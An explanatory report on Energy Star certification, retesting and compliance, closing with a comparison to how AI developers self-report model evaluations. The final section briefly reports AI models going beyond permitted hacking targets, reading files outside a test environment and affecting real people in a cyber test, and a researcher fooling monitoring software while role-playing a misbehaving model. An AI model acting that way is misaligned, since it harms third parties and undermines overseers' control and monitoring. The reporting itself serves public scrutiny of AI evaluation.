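| Year | Models tested | Models disqualified | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
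| 2011 | – | 53 | – |
| 2012 | – | 87 | 93% |
| 2014 | 2,070 | 58 | 97% |
| 2015 | Over 1,700 | 55 | About 97% |
| 2017 | Over 1,700 | 115 | 93% |
| 2019 | Nearly 2,000 | – | 94% |
| 2023 | 1,218 | 74 | 94% |

The rates for 2014 and 2015 are one minus the ratio of disqualifications to tests. The same formula gives EPA's figures for 2017 and 2023.

Compliance did not improve steadily. Disqualifications doubled between 2015 and 2017, and LED bulbs accounted for about a third of the increase. EPA disqualified 14 of the LED bulbs that finished testing in 2015 and 35 of those that finished in 2017, according to its *LED Lamps Original Equipment Manufacturer Performance Assessment* (2022).

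### What the 94 percent for 2023 means

Lighting made up 11 percent of the tests in 2023 and 61 percent of the disqualifications.

| Product | Models tested | Models disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Bulbs | 21 | 18 |
| Light fixtures | 79 | 25 |
| Decorative light strings | 32 | 2 |
| **All lighting** | **132** | **45** |
| **Everything else** | **1,086** | **29** |
| **Total** | **1,218** | **74** |

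Excluding lighting, disqualifications came to 2.7 percent of tests. They included five refrigerators and freezers, four ceiling fans, and four windows, doors or skylights. Commercial fryers had four disqualifications in only eight tests. EPA disqualified none of the 66 furnaces that certification bodies tested.

The 18 bulbs disqualified in 2023 were not necessarily among the 21 counted as tested that year, so the figures don't establish a failure rate of 86 percent. EPA's *CB Training* (2016) told certification bodies to count a bulb as tested once it had finished the short initial tests. The lifetime test takes another 6,000 hours, or 250 days of continuous running, so EPA may disqualify a bulb the year after it is counted. Far fewer bulbs were being tested by 2023 than in 2020, when 481 LED bulbs completed their tests. EPA warns in its 2023 summary that some of that year's disqualifications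 may come from earlier tests.

The 94 percent also isn't an estimate for all labelled products, because EPA may nominate up to half the models for retesting, and it often picks ones it has reason to suspect. If nominated models failed 10 percent of the time and randomly chosen ones 2 percent, an even split would produce a compliance rate of 94 percent, even though 98 percent of labelled models met the requirements.

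Other features of the count make compliance look higher than it is. EPA told certification bodies that not every failure leads to disqualification, so a model that failed a test may still count as compliant. If a selected model is no longer on sale, the certification body picks another. A manufacturer can therefore keep a noncompliant model out of the results by no longer selling it, much as some did in DOE's 2010 pilot. It is hard to say whether the count overstates or understates compliance overall.

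### The light bulbs

Bulbs were the hardest test of the system because outside testing had already failed to keep bad ones out before 2011.

The company whose brand is on a bulb often doesn't make bulbs. It buys them from an original equipment manufacturer, which may sell the same bulb to several brands, so one bad design can put many bad products in shops. In 2014, 11 compact fluorescent bulbs failed badly enough for EPA to disqualify them. Including related versions, EPA disqualified 33 models in all.

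In 2013 EPA began tracking the manufacturers behind the brands. It sent each manufacturer a letter comparing its record with the average. If a manufacturer had at least five bulbs tested and did worse than average, EPA considered more of its bulbs for retesting. Brands that bought from that manufacturer and had a bulb fail also had to document better quality control for every model it supplied.

EPA reported that the disqualification rate for compact fluorescents fell by a third from 2013 to 2016, though it had earlier put the fall at nearly half. Four of the five worst manufacturers certified no compact fluorescents under the next specification, so some of the improvement probably came from bad suppliers leaving, which is as good for shoppers as bad suppliers improving. But the new specification and the shift to LEDs could have pushed some of them out anyway, so EPA's oversight may not explain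 all of the improvement.

EPA then used the same approach for LED bulbs, which it had begun retesting in 2015:

| Year | Disqualification rate | LED bulbs disqualified | LED bulbs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15% | 14 | 92 |
| 2016 | 17% | 26 | 153 |
| 2017 | 18% | 35 | 195 |
| 2018 | 13% | 38 | 284 |
| 2019 | 13% | 37 | 293 |
| 2020 | 11% | 54 | 481 |

The rate was 17 percent over the first three years and 12 percent over the next three. With this many bulbs, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large, but a change in which bulbs EPA nominated might explain it.

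EPA made the progress in 2020 sound better than it was. It reported that the cumulative rate had fallen from 18 percent at the end of 2019 to 14 percent a year later, but the rate calculated from its yearly counts was already about 15 percent through 2019. Two large manufacturers with better-than-average records also supplied 36 percent of the bulbs tested in 2020, up from 24 percent the year before, which would have lowered the rate even if no manufacturer's bulbs had improved.

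The failures were concentrated among certain manufacturers. Of the 162 that had LED bulbs tested by the end of 2020, 53 had at least five tested. Their disqualification rates ranged from zero to 67 percent, and fourteen had no disqualifications.

Luck explains some of that range. A manufacturer whose bulbs fail at the average rate of 14 percent has a 47 percent chance of having five bulbs all pass (0.86⁵), so a perfect record on five tests is weak evidence that a manufacturer is better than average. One manufacturer had all 33 of its bulbs pass, which would have less than a 1 percent chance of happening at the average failure rate.

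The manufacturer that EPA's report calls "AQ" had 37 of its 100 tested bulbs disqualified, which bad luck also can't explain. It accounted for 7 percent of the tests but 18 percent of the disqualifications. EPA had been comparing LED manufacturers since 2017, yet in 2020 AQ still had 12 of 26 bulbs disqualified. The retests were finding its bad bulbs, but neither certification nor the extra oversight had stopped new ones from reaching shops.

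In 2021, EPA cut the share of LED bulbs that certification bodies had to retest from 10 percent to 5 percent. It cited better quality, the large number of bulbs already tested, and the cost of testing relative to the product's value. The cost argument is reasonable for a cheap bulb that has to run for 6,000 hours in testing. The quality argument is weaker, since the bulbs' 11 percent failure rate was still several times the rate for most other products.

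EPA ended its specifications for bulbs and most light fixtures on December 31, 2024. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to gains in lighting efficiency, not to the failures. A federal rule had removed most inefficient bulbs from the market, and LEDs now make up more than 90 percent of household bulb sales, according to Inside Lighting (2026).

The program's compliance rate should now rise even if no product improves. Without bulbs and light fixtures, the 2023 rate would have been 97 percent instead of 94.

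### Labels that outlast a disqualification

Retesting helps shoppers only if sellers then remove the label from products that fail. EPA's *2020 ENERGY STAR Disqualified Products Online Assessment* (2021) searched the web for the 527 models, counting all their versions, that the agency had disqualified in 2019. It found 307 still on sale or on display with a reference to Energy Star. Bulbs and light fixtures made up 90 percent of the 307.

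The brand owners had mostly cleaned up their own websites, which accounted for only 46 of the 1,351 pages that EPA found. Retailers' sites had 1,189, and many of these retailers had no direct connection to the brand owner. Amazon and its affiliates had about 10 percent of the pages that were not on brand owners' sites.

The year before, EPA had found 139 such models out of 294. It suggested the growth of online marketplaces might explain the higher share in recent years and noted that it had used a better search tool since 2017. EPA restricted the partnerships of three brand owners that did not cooperate and ended those of two others. It referred the sellers outside the brand owners' supply chains to a trademark monitoring service, and said that getting review sites to correct their listings was "often futile".

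### Did certification make things worse?

Compliance was 98 percent in the Inspector General's 2009 test and 94 percent in 2023, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2009 test covered only electronics and the 2023 figure includes bulbs.

The 2023 results for similar electronics are almost identical to the Inspector General's. For large appliances, the natural comparison is DOE's 2010 pilot.

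| Products | Before certification | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video products, monitors, printers | 1 of 60 models failed (2%) | 3 disqualified, 161 tested (2%) |
| Refrigerators, freezers, washers, dishwashers, water heaters, room air conditioners | 24 of 239 models referred to EPA (10%) | 6 disqualified, 189 tested (3%) |

The electronics results give no sign that certification made labels more or less accurate. Because 98 percent of models already passed, there was little room for improvement. EPA has since tightened some of these specifications, so a steady pass rate may be an achievement, but these results are not enough to establish that.

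The appliance results look much better and are the best evidence that certification helped, but they fall well short of proof. Most of the improvement comes from room air conditioners, which went from 13 referrals among 77 models to no disqualifications among 20. Without them, the rates are 7 percent in 2010 and 4 percent in 2023, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two columns also show different things. DOE's 24 were cases it referred to EPA, before EPA had decided whether to disqualify any models, so the earlier figure may be too high by comparison. But DOE chose its models at random, while EPA's nominations would tend to raise the 2023 figure.

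The manufacturers may differ too. In 2016 EPA told certification bodies to leave out appliance makers that took part in the verification program run by AHAM, their trade body. If that rule still applied in 2023, the 19 clothes washers and 13 dishwashers in EPA's count came from companies outside the AHAM program and are weak evidence about companies inside it.

Trade bodies' involvement doesn't seem to have produced unusually bad results, at least in heating and cooling. AHRI, the trade body for that industry, reported 97.2 percent compliance across eight of its product groups in 2012, compared with 93 percent for the program as a whole. This comparison has the same weakness as the others, because it sets heating equipment against different kinds of products, such as light bulbs.

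### The evidence that is missing

EPA required certification across the whole program at once, which made a controlled comparison very difficult. If it had started with half the product categories and added the rest two years later, the second half would have shown what happened without certification. More retesting, tougher penalties and new specifications also arrived at around the same time, and any of them could have changed the failure rate.

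Retests, like the earlier laboratory tests, cover only products that already have the label, so they can't measure how many false applications the program rejects. EPA's 2014 assessment of verification testing and disqualifications also dealt with what happens after certification.

Repeating GAO's undercover test would be the most direct way to find out what the new system stops. For example, an investigator could submit a forged report in the name of a recognised laboratory and see whether the certification body contacts the laboratory. In its 2011 follow-up, GAO instead reviewed the program's documents and interviewed its partners. It found considerable progress in putting the changes into effect, but cautioned that the interviews could not be generalised.

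EPA could give a better estimate of how many labels are wrong, without new tests, by publishing the results for randomly chosen models separately. Its 2023 summary combines them with the results for models that EPA nominated. EPA instructs certification bodies not to tell manufacturers which models it nominated, so the certification bodies know which models belong to each group.

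## What does third-party certification cost, and what can it still miss?

Third-party certification adds fees and delay, which most burden small manufacturers and electronics makers with short product cycles. It cannot correct a lax specification or a test that overstates a product's efficiency, and it relies on certification bodies that manufacturers choose and pay.

### What manufacturers told GAO

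For its 2011 review, GAO asked 23 manufacturers how certification compared with the old system. It chose them at random from partners that made household products, but cautioned that their answers might not represent the whole program.

| Compared with self-certification | Greatly increased | Somewhat increased | No change | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting the label | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
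| Time to get approval | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Only nine of the 23 had submitted a product since the requirement began, so at least 12 of the 21 that reported higher costs based their answers on what they expected or had heard. All nine had used an outside laboratory, and one had trouble finding a laboratory.

Eight manufacturers had considered labelling fewer products, two had considered leaving the program, four had thought of labelling more, and nine planned no change. The question covered all the recent changes to the program, including a new "Most Efficient" award that some manufacturers disliked, so certification was not the only reason for their answers. EPA did not track how many partners refused to sign the new agreement in 2010, which would have been better evidence than stated plans. Certification bodies had approved about 10,000 new products by May 2011, so manufacturers did not leave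 en masse.

EPA had paid $1,200 to $1,500 a model to test computers and monitors, which gives a rough idea of the laboratory's part of the cost. The certification body's own fee is extra, and GAO didn't publish any fees. A $1,500 test adds 1.5 cents to the cost of each monitor if the manufacturer makes 100,000, but $30 to each unit of a specialist product if it makes only 50. One manufacturer told GAO that companies making specialty or one-of-a-kind products would have to drop out for this reason.

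Manufacturers had to test their products under self-certification too, but the retests were a new cost. If each retest costs $1,500 and a certification body retests 5 percent of its models a year, the average is $75 a year per model, plus the price of the product. Retesting refrigerators costs more because the certification body has to obtain four units.

Many of the retailers, states and utilities that GAO interviewed thought certification made the program more credible. Manufacturers were paying for it, so these groups had less reason to mind the expense, but the states and utilities were also paying rebates based on the label.

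### A voluntary program with no outside appeal

Manufacturers also complained that Energy Star had begun to act like a regulator without a regulator's safeguards. Nine of the 23 said that retailers' demand for the label had been a very or extremely important reason to seek it, although eight said it hadn't mattered at all. Another manufacturer couldn't realistically leave the program because it sold almost entirely to governments, which had to buy Energy Star products.

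US regulators normally have to publish proposed rules and let the public comment. Some agencies also have an independent appeals office. GAO's example was the Department of Agriculture's National Appeals Division, which hears complaints about the department's decisions. Energy Star had no equivalent, and an EPA official told GAO that the agency's disqualifications were final and that courts could not review them.

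One maker of LED lighting told GAO that EPA had asked it for more tests than it required of competitors using a different technology. EPA reduced the number after discussions, but the manufacturer still thought the agency had never properly explained the requirement, and it had nobody else to ask. Of the 15 manufacturers that rated the program's handling of disputes, six called it good, five fair and four poor. Of the eight that knew the disqualification procedure, six considered it fair and two had no opinion.

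GAO worried that a mistake in a retest could disqualify an efficient product, which would hurt shoppers as well as the manufacturer. It recommended that EPA assess whether it needed an independent review of disqualifications and specifications. EPA neither agreed nor disagreed, and under its 2018 procedures it still decided appeals against its own disqualifications.

Several partners liked the program's informality, which let it adapt faster than an ordinary regulator. That is a good reason not to put every specification through formal rulemaking, but a weaker one for refusing appeals of disqualifications. EPA's counts above range from 53 to 115 disqualifications a year, and an independent panel could have handled that many appeals without slowing the rest of the program.

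### The bills to bring back self-certification

Electronics makers fought the certification requirement hardest. Business Week's *Electronics Manufacturers Consider Tuning Out Government's Energy-Efficiency Program* (2012) reported that some were thinking of leaving the program by May 2012. Their trade body, the Consumer Technology Association (2020), was still asking Congress for relief eight years later, and credited Senators Wicker and Landrieu with introducing the original proposal. A section on Energy Star certification appeared in a bill before Congress as early as 2013–14, and the idea reappeared in a 2017 House draft and a 2019 House bill.

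A 2017 draft bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee would have given DOE 180 days to revise the certification rules for consumer, home and office electronics. According to the law firm HWG's *Whither Energy Star* (2017), it would have let a company stop using a certification body after complying with every program requirement for at least 18 months.

Johnson (2017) made the trade body's case in *Written Statement of Douglas K. Johnson*, his testimony to the House subcommittee considering the draft. Many electronics earn thin margins and must reach shops quickly, so Johnson argued that certification gave companies a reason not to take part. That would matter for energy use, because electronics had produced more than half of the electricity savings from Energy Star products as of 2015. Under the draft, companies with a good record would earn an exemption from certification, but would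 lose it if they broke the rules. Retests of products on the market would continue.

Electronics had a good record in both the Inspector General's 2009 test and the 2023 retests, so certification may have added very little accuracy for them. The 18-month condition would also have kept out GAO's four invented firms, which had no record, although a fraudster could have met it by certifying one genuine product and waiting.

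The Alliance to Save Energy opposed the draft. Its president, Kateri Callahan, told the hearing that the test for any change should be "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", according to the group's *Energy Star Bill Could Weaken Successful Program* (2017). The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Energy Star Success* warned that the exemption would severely weaken the check before sale and invite cheating like Volkswagen's.

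Volkswagen is an odd example because it programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. An outside laboratory running the same test would get the same misleading result, and a certification body reviewing the laboratory's report would see only that result.

A better objection is that 18 months without a failure may only mean 18 months without a test. Suppose a company has ten labelled models and each has a 5 percent chance of a retest in any year, the current minimum for computers and televisions. Over 18 months that makes the equivalent of 15 yearly chances, so the probability that nobody tests any of the ten is:

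0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46 percent

Nearly half of such companies would have earned the exemption without being retested. Congress could instead have required companies to pass a set number of random tests. A manufacturer whose models fail 14 percent of the time, the average for LED bulbs through 2020, has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 in a row (0.86²⁰). But small companies, which Johnson said certification hurt most, would have struggled to collect 20 results.

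Certification bodies retest the models they have certified, but a self-certified television would have had no certification body. Keeping the promised retests would also have required someone else to choose the television, buy it and bill the company.

None of this became law. According to HWG, there was no consensus at the 2017 hearing on several parts of the draft, including a proposal to move Energy Star to DOE. LegiScan's *Energy Savings and Industrial Competitiveness Act of 2019* (2019) shows that the 2019 House bill died after it was referred to a subcommittee.

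### When the manufacturer pays the certifier

A certification body that rejects many models risks losing clients to one that rejects fewer. The best evidence on how much this can matter comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a randomised experiment on this system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

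The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half stayed in the usual system, in which the factory chose its auditor and paid whatever fee the two agreed. The researchers changed several things for the others:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
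- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were reporting the results their clients needed.

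Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference must have come from the incentives rather than the auditors' training or character.

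The experiment doesn't show which change produced the result, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Central payment might achieve little if nobody checked the auditor's work. A factory that fails an audit may face expensive new equipment or a shutdown, whereas a refrigerator that misses Energy Star can still be sold without the label, so an Energy Star certification body probably faces less pressure to pass a failing product.

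Energy Star also has some protections that Gujarat's usual system lacked. Its retests resemble the engineers' return visits, and their failure rate has been far below 59 percent. But the body that certified a refrigerator also arranges its retest, and the brand owner pays for both. If the refrigerator fails, the client loses the label, and the failure suggests that the certification body may have made a mistake the first time. An outside laboratory measures the refrigerator, which limits what a lenient certification body could do, but the body still chooses the laboratory and handles the result.

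DOE's own tests are closer to the Gujarat reform because the government pays for them. But they can't measure how lenient certification bodies are in general, since DOE picks products it already has some reason to test. The program could move closer to the Gujarat reform, at little extra cost, by giving each retest to a randomly chosen certification body other than the one that approved the product. Brand owners could pay into a common fund instead of paying their own certifier, so they would still bear the cost but no longer choose who received the money.

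### When the specification is too easy

Certification bodies check whether products meet a specification, but they can't correct one that is too easy to meet. *ENERGY STAR Label Needs to Assure Superior Energy Conservation Performance*, published by EPA's Office of Inspector General in October 2010, shortly before the new system started, reported that 98 percent of computers, 95 percent of monitors, 90 percent of fax machines and 99 percent of mailing machines qualified before EPA revised the specifications. A certification body could have correctly approved nearly every computer on the market, and the label would have been almost useless to buyers choosing between them.

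The auditors thought this conflicted with the 2005 law, which describes labels for products that meet "the highest energy conservation standards". In September 2010 EPA replied that the program aimed to influence as many purchases as possible, not to promote such products. It reasoned that ordinary buyers will choose an efficient product if it costs no more and works as well. Three weeks later, after meeting with the auditors, EPA sent a second reply that gave the law's wording as the program's goal. The auditors took the two answers as a sign that the program had no settled direction.

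EPA's first answer was partly right. An easier label can save more energy than a demanding one if it influences enough additional buyers. Among 1,000 monitor buyers, a demanding label that leads 50 to save 100 kilowatt-hours a year each saves 5,000 in total, while an easier label that leads 400 to save 30 each saves 12,000. But a label saves energy only if it changes what people buy. If 95 percent of monitors already qualify, most buyers would have chosen a qualifying one anyway. The high share may be a sign of past success, but the program then needs a tougher threshold.

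The agencies' 2009 agreement called for reviewing specifications for appliances and other long-lived products at least every three years, or when labelled products reached about 35 percent of the market. It called for updating those for fast-changing products, such as office equipment, about every two years. The agreement had some effect. GAO reported that more than 87 percent of standard dishwasher models would have met the old specification, while EPA expected 21 percent to meet the new one. For gas furnaces, EPA expected only 8 to 13 percent of available models to qualify at first. The new thresholds made the label worth more without changing the certification body's work.

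### When the product behaves differently under test

A television can pass a properly conducted test and still use far more electricity at home than it did in the test. The Natural Resources Defense Council reported tests of Samsung, LG and Vizio televisions in *The Secret Costs of Manufacturers Exploiting Loopholes in the Government's TV Energy Test* (2016). DOE's procedure measured a television's power while it played a ten-minute video with unusually frequent cuts between scenes. Samsung and LG sets dimmed the screen when the picture changed quickly, which saved a good deal of power during the test video but much less during ordinary programmes.

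The group also found that sets from all three companies turned off energy-saving features when a viewer changed the picture setting, usually with little or no warning. The government test used the default picture setting, so it never measured the effect. The group said some sets could then use up to twice the energy listed on their labels. It estimated that the extra electricity could cost owners of recent models up to $1.2 billion over the life of the sets.

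Samsung had answered a similar accusation in Europe the year before. It denied that the dimming feature came on only for tests, and said it was a default setting that also worked in homes. That may well be true, and it is an important difference from Volkswagen, whose software recognised the test. The environmental group said the manufacturers' conduct was apparently legal, though it thought they had acted in bad faith. A manufacturer can get much the same benefit without detecting the test, by building a feature that happens to suit the test video.

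The same pattern appeared in the LG refrigerator dispute. Outside laboratories could help there because DOE and LG disagreed about how to run the test, specifically which parts had to be running. With the televisions, everyone could follow the procedure correctly and still get a number that didn't reflect energy use in homes. This also weakens Johnson's argument from the electronics industry's compliance record, since televisions that dimmed for the test video counted as compliant.

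To remedy the problem, DOE adopted a better television test procedure in 2023, seven years after the environmental group's report. A certification body that had noticed the problem in 2016 would still have had to certify the sets.

### When the agency steps back

Manufacturers pay for certification and retests, so a federal budget cut doesn't directly stop this work. But certification bodies can't tighten a specification or disqualify a product. The government does both, with less legal power than its role suggests. GAO noted in 2011 that EPA had no authority under the Energy Star law to enforce the program's rules. EPA relied instead on its trademark and on the agreements companies had signed, which work only if the agency is willing to use them.

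In May 2025 the EPA planned to close the Energy Star program. *E.P.A. Plans to Shut Down the Energy Star Program* (Friedman and Elliott, 2025) used documents and a recording of a meeting to report that EPA managers had told staff the agency would eliminate the divisions responsible for climate change and energy efficiency. A chart at the meeting marked Energy Star for closure, according to CBS News' *Trump administration plans to eliminate the Energy Star program after 3 decades*. The administration then proposed no money for the EPA office that ran the program.

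Congress required EPA to spend at least $33 million on Energy Star in the 2026 budget year. EPA's funding for the program had already fallen from $53.3 million in 2011 to $32.1 million in 2024, a cut of 40 percent before adjusting for inflation.

Energy Star survived, but the Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that EPA had not worked on updating the program's specifications since early 2025. A few updates that EPA had finished earlier were still due to take effect, including one for furnaces on July 31, 2026 (Energy Star, 2025). Otherwise the thresholds have not changed for nearly two years, about as long as the 2009 timetable allowed between updates for office equipment. As manufacturers improve their products, more models will qualify without any effort to earn the label, which is how 98 percent of computers once came to meet the requirement.

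On March 3, 2026, EPA and DOE signed the agreement that made DOE the lead agency. It runs for ten years but isn't binding, and either agency can leave with a year's notice. It replaced the 2009 arrangements and set no new timetable for reviewing specifications. The agencies gave themselves 90 days to write a transition plan and finished it on August 28, nearly three months late. EPA expects the whole transfer, including the databases, to be complete by July 2027.

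DOE has a lot to take on, since it spent $3.6 million on Energy Star in 2024, about a ninth of what EPA spent. Utility Dive reports that, under the plan, DOE will recruit staff and EPA will pass on whatever remains of its 2026 money. Todd Sims of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association told Facilities Dive that DOE was well placed to run the program, but questioned whether it could promote the label as well as EPA had. DOE's record also counts against it, because it failed to carry out an earlier plan to check appliances more closely.

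DOE will take over the trademark and the partnership agreements, along with agreements with Canada, Japan and Switzerland, according to *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026), an article from ASA, a trade association of heating and plumbing equipment distributors. The Congressional Research Service notes that some certification agreements are with EPA alone and that the agencies would need to modify them.

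EPA recognises the certification bodies and laboratories, and they report failed products to EPA. The simplest solution would be for DOE to accept every existing recognition on the day it takes over. If DOE asked the certification bodies and laboratories to reapply, a manufacturer could have a valid test result for a new refrigerator but no recognised body to certify it.

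## Which AI results do developers report themselves, and who checks them?

AI developers run most of the tests on their own models and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed their risk thresholds. Outsiders can reproduce many capability scores once a model is on sale, but they can check most safety results only with the developer's help.

### What developers publish at launch

A developer usually publishes a new model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. It also publishes a system card, a document of up to a few hundred pages that reports safety tests and the developer's judgment of how dangerous the model is.

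On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reported that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI also built a safety test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, compared with 0 percent for Astra.

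OpenAI wrote that test, ran it and reported the result. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, including that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, according to the card's change log. In another test, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. An outsider could not repeat that test without OpenAI's internal tasks.

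Developers also set the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on the company's updated thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons. A developer that sets a threshold, tests the model and judges the result does the three jobs that Energy Star divides among EPA, a laboratory and a certification body.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that scores rise a little with each model and that Anthropic uses its judgment to decide whether the rise crosses a threshold. Mowshowitz thought most of these decisions were good, but wanted to know what score would have triggered the next biological threshold. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the company applied its own rule correctly.

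### One release, claim by claim

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. The table sorts some of the card's claims by who could check them.

| Who could check the claim | Examples |
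|---|---|
| Only Anthropic | The model got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses during internal use; a review of the training data found certain kinds of misbehaviour; internal measures showed how far the model speeds up Anthropic's research |
| An outsider with Anthropic's help | METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested the model's research ability before release; a testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment |
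| An outsider alone | Fable 5.1's scores on public benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Pro (coding) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from many academic fields) |

An outsider needs to know the settings to check a result, even on a public benchmark. Anthropic's card includes the blocklist it used to keep a model with web search from finding the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. In June, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the previous Fable model, Anthropic corrected the effort setting for the model's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high". Anyone who had followed the original description would have run the test at the wrong setting.

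Customers get Fable 5.1 with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic measured many of the model's dangerous abilities on Mythos 5.1 or on a version without safeguards, so ordinary customers cannot reproduce those results.

The threshold judgments are even harder to check. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. That criticism is fair, but it would apply equally to a reassuring score.

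Outsiders can check only part of some claims. On its launch page *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anyone who has the formal proof can check it by computer, but only Anthropic can confirm the 30 hours.

### Who the external evaluators are

Four organisations do much of the outside testing:

| Evaluator | What it is | Who pays | What it can usually test |
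|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | The UK government | Models before release, if the developer submits them |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors, with free model use from developers | Public models, plus unreleased models and internal data by agreement |
| Epoch AI | Research group | Mostly grants, with some commissioned work | Mostly public models |
| Artificial Analysis | Company | Customers for its data and testing | Mostly public models |

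Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can pay for access to a public model like any other customer, choose their own tests and publish the scores, all without the developer's approval. But they cannot see a developer's training data or how its staff use a model, and they get most models only after release.

The UK institute can test models earlier, and it has found important problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the 21 percent does not estimate how often the model misbehaves for customers.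 In its September card, Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers to submit their models. Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first model that Anthropic released without the institute's pre-release testing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*; Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The November system card for its successor did include a section on the institute's tests.

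A drawback of early access is that the developer may change the product afterwards. The institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Customers had to rely on statements from OpenAI and testers it had engaged that the fix worked.

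### What METR can see and publish

METR has had the deepest access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) also reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

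The terms of access for outside reviewers vary a good deal. For one review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR's staff worked only from the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

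In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they assess, though it still chose its evaluators.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compared this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor.

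METR's reviews have not been lenient, however. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original, to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticise a risk report but no developer needs its approval for a model.

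### Where outside results differed

The best-known gap between a developer's reported result and an outside test concerns OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark on which no earlier model had passed 2 percent. Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent.

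The December figure may still have been accurate. OpenAI had used more computing power per problem than customers would get, and Epoch AI used a newer and larger set of problems. The public o3 was also a different version, tuned for everyday use. OpenAI's December chart included a lower score, from a run with less computing power, that roughly matched Epoch AI's. Even so, a customer who remembered the 25 percent figure would have been disappointed.

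With Meta's Llama 4, the gap arose because the advertised score came from a different version than the one released. LMArena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. In April 2025, Meta advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the site, but it had earned that score with an "experimental" version that was tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. This is much like a manufacturer sending the laboratory a refrigerator with extra insulation and disclosing this in small print.

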